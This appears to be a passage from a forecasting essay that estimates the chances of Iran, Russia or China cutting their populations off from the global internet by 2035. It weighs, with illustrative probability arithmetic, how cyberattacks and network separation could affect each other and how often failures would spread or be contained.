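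No country whose people already had widespread internet access has gone into standing separation, so the base rate is zero. The table gives illustrative chances that a government will have separated its whole population by the end of 2035. North Korea will probably still be separated then, but it has very few internet users.

| Country | Internet users | Illustrative chance | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
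| Iran | 75 million | 25% | It has a working domestic network, but its 86-day cut was very expensive |
| Russia | 130 million | 20% | It is extending mobile allowlists, but home broadband still reaches foreign sites |
| China | 1.1 billion | 5% | It could do it most easily, but filtering already gives it control without losing trade |

If the three countries decided independently, the chance that at least one would separate would be 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 43%. But the expected number of people affected is only about 100 million, or 1.6% of the world's users. China accounts for more than half of that, although it is the least likely of the three to separate. It therefore matters most when forecasting how many people will live in separate networks, while Iran and Russia matter most when forecasting whether another country will separate.

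A full split requires a longer chain of events. Suppose there is a 10% chance by 2035 of a war or hostile order that threatens a large country's domain names or addresses, a 30% chance that the country responds by making its own incompatible system compulsory, and a 50% chance that the system is still in place a year later. The chance that all three happen is 1.5%. If there were then a 20% chance that other large countries joined it in a rival bloc, the chance of a world divided between blocs would be 0.3%. Both probabilities would be higher if the same war pushed several countries to leave together.

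### How attacks and division affect each other

A serious AI attack would make separation more likely. Disconnecting is a natural defence. Some websites did it during the PHP emergency, and a government that controls a few international gateways can do it for a whole country. It could also keep the restrictions afterwards, as Russia did with the blocks it imposed after invading Ukraine. For example, if the chance of a serious attack by 2035 were 20%, and Russia's chance of separation were 15% without an attack and 40% with one, its total chance would be 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 20%, the figure in the table.

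Separation might also raise the chance of an attack. A government whose banks and shops run on a domestic network has less to lose if the global internet fails, so it has less reason to hold back in a war. It would also have less reason to warn foreign engineers about a flaw it had found.

Separate networks can keep some failures from spreading. A border filter could stop a worm from scanning foreign addresses, and China largely escaped the CrowdStrike outage. But China was protected because it used different suppliers, which a country can do while staying connected. Separation can also create new weak points. If everyone in a country depends on one messaging app, one certificate authority and a few gateways, a single fault can affect them all. A separate network also has fewer outside researchers looking for its flaws.

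Suppose a single global network has a 1% chance of collapsing in a given year. If it split into two equal halves with weaker defences, each might have a 1.5% chance. If the halves failed independently, the chance of both collapsing in the same year would be only about 0.02%, but the chance of at least one collapsing would be about 3%. Splitting the network would therefore make a total collapse much less likely, but raise the average share of users cut off from 1% to 1.5%. The reduction in the risk of total collapse would be smaller if both halves still ran the same software, or if the war that divided them also led each side to attack the other's network.
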